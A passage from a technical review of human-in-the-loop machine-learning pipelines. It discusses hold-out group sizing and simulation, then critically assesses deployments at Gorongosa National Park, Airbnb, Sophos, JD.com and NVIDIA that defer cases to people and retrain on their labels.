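A population four times as large needs a hold-out group only twice as large. In the paper's example, a score guides the use of aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and doctors update the score every five years. The best hold-out size was 10,271 of about 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313 with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little, though a group somewhat too large is safer than one too small. These figures are only illustrative, because they rely partly on synthetic data and the paper's text gives the reduction in risk from aspirin as 37%, while its formula implies 63%.

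Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding no one out can be the less ethical choice, because an inaccurate update harms everyone who depends on it. In their simulation, the cost of naive updating rose sharply over time, while the cost of the hold-out strategies stayed low. However, a hold-out group doesn't measure delay or fatigue, and it provides outcome data only where someone eventually learns the outcome, which doesn't happen with rejected job applicants.

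#### Simulation

Of these designs, only simulation lets the company know every correct answer and rerun the same year with half the staff. It can reveal a backlog or an early-optimism trap before anyone is affected. It can also test an evaluation method, as Si did by comparing identical ranking rules. Its conclusions depend on how the simulated reviewers behave. If these reviewers err independently and never tire, committees and heavy workloads will look better than they are.

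A company can check a simulator by fitting it to the first half of last year's records and comparing its predicted queues, disagreements and audit errors with those of the second half. A good match supports the simulator's predictions for similar workloads. It is weak evidence for predictions at 95% coverage if the pipeline has never gone above 80%, because at that level reviewers would see a mix of cases they have never faced.

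## What have pipelines achieved in real use?

Published accounts of working systems usually cover only part of the loop. In some systems, people still handle every case. In others, the model decides many cases alone, but the published results don't show how its accuracy changed from one retraining to the next.

### Wildlife photographs in Mozambique

In an early example, *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021), Miao, Liu and colleagues sorted photographs from 60 motion-activated cameras in Gorongosa National Park. They estimated that a trained expert would need about 200 working days to label a million such images.

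Their pipeline defers an image when the evidence for every known species is weak. It measures this with a score based on the network's raw outputs f₁ to f_K, one for each category:

$$-E(x)=T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

T is a constant. With two categories and T = 1, outputs of 10 and 5 give a score of about 10, while outputs of 2 and −3 give a score of about 2. Softmax would assign the first category a probability of 99.3% in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between the outputs. A threshold on softmax confidence would therefore treat the two images alike, but a threshold on this score can send the second one to a person.

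Miao and colleagues imitated two periods of data collection by randomly splitting their existing images into two batches. The first contained 26 categories, and the second contained those plus 15 more. A model trained on the first batch was confident about 78.7% of the training images in the second, and 92.4% of its predictions for those images were right. These predictions became pseudo-labels, and people labelled the other 21.3%. After retraining on the human labels and pseudo-labels, the model's accuracy averaged 77.2% across categories, compared with 75.8% for ordinary retraining with human labels for every image.

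The pipeline also used a technique that helps with rare species, and the fully labelled model did not, so this comparison does not show that pseudo-labels are as good as human ones. With both the technique and the pseudo-labels removed, the pipeline's accuracy was 69.2%, but the technique was not tested with full human labels.

The average also gives every category equal weight, so the serval, with 41 training images, counts as much as the waterbuck, with 17,938. The pipeline did worse than full labelling on each of the nine most common categories. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 81.1% for baboons and from 84.5% to 72.3% for bushbuck. Weighted by number of training images, accuracy was about 82% with the pipeline and 88% with full labelling. The pipeline's gains were mostly on rare animals, which had small test sets. Accuracy on servals rose from 45% to 60%, which is three more correct images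 out of 20.

The pipeline also failed to flag some images of new species. It sent people 75.7% of the training images from the 15 new categories. The rest received pseudo-labels that had to be wrong, because the model could only assign categories it already knew.

#### The next batch of images

Miao and colleagues then applied the model to 623,333 new images from the same sites. It was again confident about 78.7% of them, or roughly 490,600. Two experts checked 1,000 of these predictions and found 88.6% right. At that rate, about 56,000 wrong labels (between about 47,000 and 66,000, allowing for sampling error) could enter the next round of training, alongside about 133,000 labels from people.

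Pseudo-labels tend to repeat the model's existing confusions, so their errors may do more harm than scattered mistakes would in such a large dataset. Miao and colleagues did not retrain on the new images, so the experiment cannot show how much harm these errors would have done. They recommend that experts check a random sample of confident predictions in every period to keep errors from spreading through repeated training.

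The new images included two species the model had never seen. The pipeline deferred 20 of 24 images of African wild dogs and four of five images of leopards. This is encouraging for a park that wants to know when a species has returned, though 29 images are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

### Customer support at Airbnb

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot in which 40 customer-support workers labelled more than 5,000 cases as part of their daily work. For each customer message, the system found relevant documents and a language model drafted two replies. The worker provided four kinds of annotation:

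- which draft was better, and by how much
- whether the worker would use it, and why
- which of the retrieved documents were relevant
- what information was missing.

A person handled every conversation, so the pilot tested retraining on labels from daily work more than it tested deferral. Airbnb's previous method, in which people annotated past cases as a separate task, took three months to produce an updated model, while the new method took weeks. The table compares models trained on each kind of annotation.

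| Measure | Before | Separate annotation | Annotation during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

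Separate annotation achieved 41% to 70% of each gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from having more labels of either kind. The test may also favour the new method, because the test cases came from the same annotation system as the new training data.

The helpfulness scores came from automated judges that agreed with experts about 80% of the time. In direct comparisons, people preferred the new model's replies 60% of the time and the old model's 33%. Workers' use of the suggested replies rose by 4.5%.

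#### Cleaning the labels

Before retraining, a language model filtered out annotations that seemed inconsistent or unreliable. It removed 14.3% of the examples for the document-search models and 34.5% of those for the reply model. Filtering raised the share of relevant documents found from 0.670 to 0.708 and the overlap with people's sources from 0.112 to 0.131, but it barely changed helpfulness and correctness.

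Before filtering, annotation during work scored exactly the same as separate annotation on both document measures and on source overlap. Unless this is a reporting error, its advantage on these measures appeared only after the filter removed the worst examples. The filter also lets a model influence which human answers count. A pipeline that uses such a filter should have people check a sample of the rejected labels, in case it rejects reviewers who are right for unusual reasons.

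Workers' actions were a useful check on their stated preferences. Training only on drafts that workers had clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered source overlap from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on preferred drafts that workers had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and source overlap rose to 0.137.

#### When to ask for a label

In another test, with about 2,000 cases, workers annotated either during the conversation or after it. Timing made little difference to the first three kinds of annotation. For missing information, checkers agreed with 76.5% of the immediate annotations and 63.9% of the delayed ones, probably because workers had forgotten what they had needed to look up. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing information immediately if the customer can wait, and leaving the rest until later.

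The four annotation steps also took an average of ten minutes per case in total, even excluding the most extreme values. At 11 cases a day, that is almost two hours. Zhao and colleagues report that the annotators remained as productive as their coworkers, but warn that people may tire of the work over a longer period.

The published results compare the system before and after an update but do not follow it through several rounds. Forty people who each annotate 11 cases a day would finish 5,000 cases in less than 12 working days. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too short to show how annotation habits would change.

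In one test, training on a mix of old and new annotations improved the precision of document search by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new annotations alone. A company that discards its old annotations to stay current may therefore do worse even on recent cases.

### Security alerts at Sophos

At the security company Sophos, analysts decide which alerts from customers' networks to investigate. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that closes some of these alerts before an analyst sees them. Of the deployments in this section, it comes closest to a closed deferral pipeline, because the analysts' decisions on the remaining alerts become the training labels.

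AACT predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert. Its most important inputs are the rates at which analysts investigated alerts involving the same type of attack or the same item, such as a user account, over the past day, week and month. If analysts investigated eight of the last ten alerts about an account, the next one is more likely to reach them.

The system updates these rates within five minutes, so an analyst's decision can change how AACT treats the next alert long before anyone retrains the model. This lets it adapt quickly to a new attack, but if an analyst wrongly dismisses an alert, that mistake affects later alerts just as quickly.

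AACT has two safeguards against problems described earlier. It does not train on alerts that it closed itself. This exclusion removed 728,834 of the 1,202,868 alerts in one six-month dataset. It also sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, to estimate its error rate and collect new labels.

The sample contains equal numbers of alerts from each category, so it includes rare categories that a simple random sample might miss. The results then need weighting by each category's share of the closed alerts.

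#### Six months of results

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its false-negative rate was 1.36%, which normally means it closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation. If 13.5% of alerts deserved investigation, as in the training dataset before closed alerts were removed, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700. Turcotte and colleagues put the number of wrongly closed alerts at less than one per customer per week.

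Most of these mistakes had limited consequences, because the same security event usually triggered other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Turcotte and colleagues traced the two exceptions to analysts who had mislabelled alerts. Random review cannot catch these errors if the reviewers make the same mistake. Customers report most mislabelled alerts, and Sophos corrects the labels before retraining. But an attack that neither the analysts nor the customer notices would still be labelled harmless.

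In a test on the alerts that analysts had handled, a newly trained model could have closed another 34%, with a false-negative rate of 1.5%. Together with the earlier automatic closures, that would have removed about 74% of the alerts in the dataset. However, the test excluded all the alerts that earlier versions had closed, so it gives little evidence of how the new model would treat them.

Retraining takes only about 26 minutes. The published results combine all six months, so they show that the system worked well over that period but not whether each new version was better than the last.

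#### Feedback from a simulated analyst

In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 weeks in which a deferrer learned from an analyst's feedback. The analyst was also simulated, and its answers were the dataset's correct labels. The deferrer reduced deferrals by 37% on one dataset and was more accurate than the alternatives.

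The classifier also stayed fixed. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest retraining it on the stored answers, but they left this out to test the deferrer under stable conditions. The study therefore shows that a deferrer can learn from correct feedback, which is easier than learning from a tired or mistaken analyst.

### Fraud investigations at JD.com

*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from two rounds of retraining with real reviewers at the Chinese retailer JD.com. A language model examines suspicious orders and gives investigators a verdict with its reasons. Investigators correct its mistakes while reviewing cases, and the corrections become training data.

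The system tracks how often experts accept the model's answer, averaged over the past seven days. If this rate drops by 5% from its level after the previous update, retraining starts automatically. This happened twice in 90 days. Acceptance settled at 86% after the first retraining and 87% after the second.

These results suggest that the system can recover when fraudsters change tactics, but they don't isolate the effect of retraining, because investigators could also add facts about new scams to a knowledge base, which the model used immediately. Retraining also starts only after acceptance falls, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway, for example if a difficult wave of fraud had ended. Having the old model handle a group of cases would have helped separate these explanations.

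Lu and colleagues also cite a gradual rise in acceptance over about seven days after retraining as evidence that the update worked. But a seven-day average takes seven days to fully reflect even a sudden change. If acceptance jumped from 80% to 87% overnight and stayed there, the average would rise by one point a day for a week.

#### Acceptance and accuracy

A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. Before the 90-day study, Lu and colleagues compared SHERLOCK with JD.com's older fraud detectors on 1,000 cases that 15 senior experts had judged, and in a live trial that measured acceptance. The table shows the results for SHERLOCK's most accurate version on the expert-judged cases.

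| Measure | Older system | SHERLOCK |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases that were fraudulent | 95% | 89% |
| Fraudulent cases that it flagged | 82% | 84% |
| Honest cases that it flagged | 4% | 10% |
| Answers that experts accepted in the live trial | 31% | 82% |

SHERLOCK found slightly more fraud but flagged more than twice as many honest cases, so better verdicts alone can't explain the large rise in acceptance. The older system explained its verdicts with standard templates, and investigators may have accepted SHERLOCK's answers more often because its explanations were more useful. Well-written explanations may also have persuaded them to accept wrong verdicts.

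In the live trial, the average review time also fell from 15.24 minutes to 3.13. Investigators may have been faster because they no longer had to gather the evidence themselves, or because they checked it less carefully. JD.com could have tested which explanation was right by having some investigators judge a sample of cases without seeing the model's answer.

Lu and colleagues also report that the number of cases reviewed per day rose from 945 to 4,600. This is probably the same time saving expressed another way, because multiplying the cases by the average review time gives 240 hours of work a day for both systems.

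### Shorter trials and feedback from complaints

Two other trials measured the share of alerts that were worth investigating. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a system looked for money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. During a month of live use with three analysts, the share of useful alerts rose from 61% to over 89%. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a five-month trial in which investigators reviewed 173 alerts from a model and 1,925 from existing rules. The model's alerts were correct more often than the rules' alerts.

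Neither measure counts the cases that a model failed to flag. A system that raised one alert a month and was always right would have a perfect score. To find missed cases, investigators would have to review some accounts that produced no alert.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) shows how a company might start using a model before letting it decide cases alone. In a 22-day deployment for checking shipping records, the system suggested answers while auditors continued to review every record. After at least five similar errors, the design was to change one or two rules and then test the change on past cases. Letting cases skip review when the model was confident was a later step. Because auditors reviewed every record, every case had a label, which avoids selective labels, but the company saves less work until some cases can skip review.

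An assistant at the chip company NVIDIA learned from users' complaints. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, examined 495 answers that employees had marked as bad over three months. They found 26 questions that the system had sent to the wrong specialist component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays. After fine-tuning, a much smaller model chose the right component 96% of the time and responded 70% faster than the original model.

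Complaints are an even more selective source of labels than deferred cases. The system received about 2,000 questions a week, and the 495 complaints amount to roughly 2% of all questions. Users may not notice a wrong answer that sounds convincing. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that few people gave feedback and that some of it misidentified the problem.

### Comparing the field results

The table covers the four deployments with the most detailed results.

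| | Gorongosa | Airbnb | Sophos | JD.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the model decided alone | 78.7% | None | 61% | None |
| Main saving | Fewer images to label | Updates in weeks instead of months | Fewer alerts to review | 79.5% less time per review |
| Labels for retraining | People's labels and pseudo-labels | Workers' annotations, filtered by a model | Analysts' decisions, including sampled closures | Experts' corrections |
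| Outside check | Experts reviewed 1,000 confident predictions | Reviewers compared annotations with workers' replies | Customers reported errors | Experts labelled 1,000 test cases before the 90-day study |
| Retraining rounds with separate results | One, on a random split | One | None | Two |
| Observation | One later batch of images | A short pilot | Six months | 90 days |

The savings at Sophos and JD.com are not directly comparable. Sophos's analysts never saw most of the alerts that AACT closed, so wrongly closed alerts could go unnoticed. At JD.com, a person still looked at each case and could catch the model's mistakes, but had only about three minutes to do so.

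The outside checks also differ in strength. At Gorongosa, experts examined the model's confident answers directly, but only once. Airbnb's reviewers checked whether a worker's annotations matched the reply the worker sent, which can reveal careless labelling but not a misunderstanding of the policy. Sophos had the most useful continuous check, because its analysts regularly reviewed alerts the model had marked for closure. However, the same group of analysts also supplied the training labels, which weakens the check.

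None of the four measured several rounds of retraining in a pipeline whose model decided cases on its own. Sophos is best placed to do so because it already collects the necessary sample. It could report the false-negative rate for each version of the model and have a second team judge some of the sampled alerts without seeing the first team's answers.
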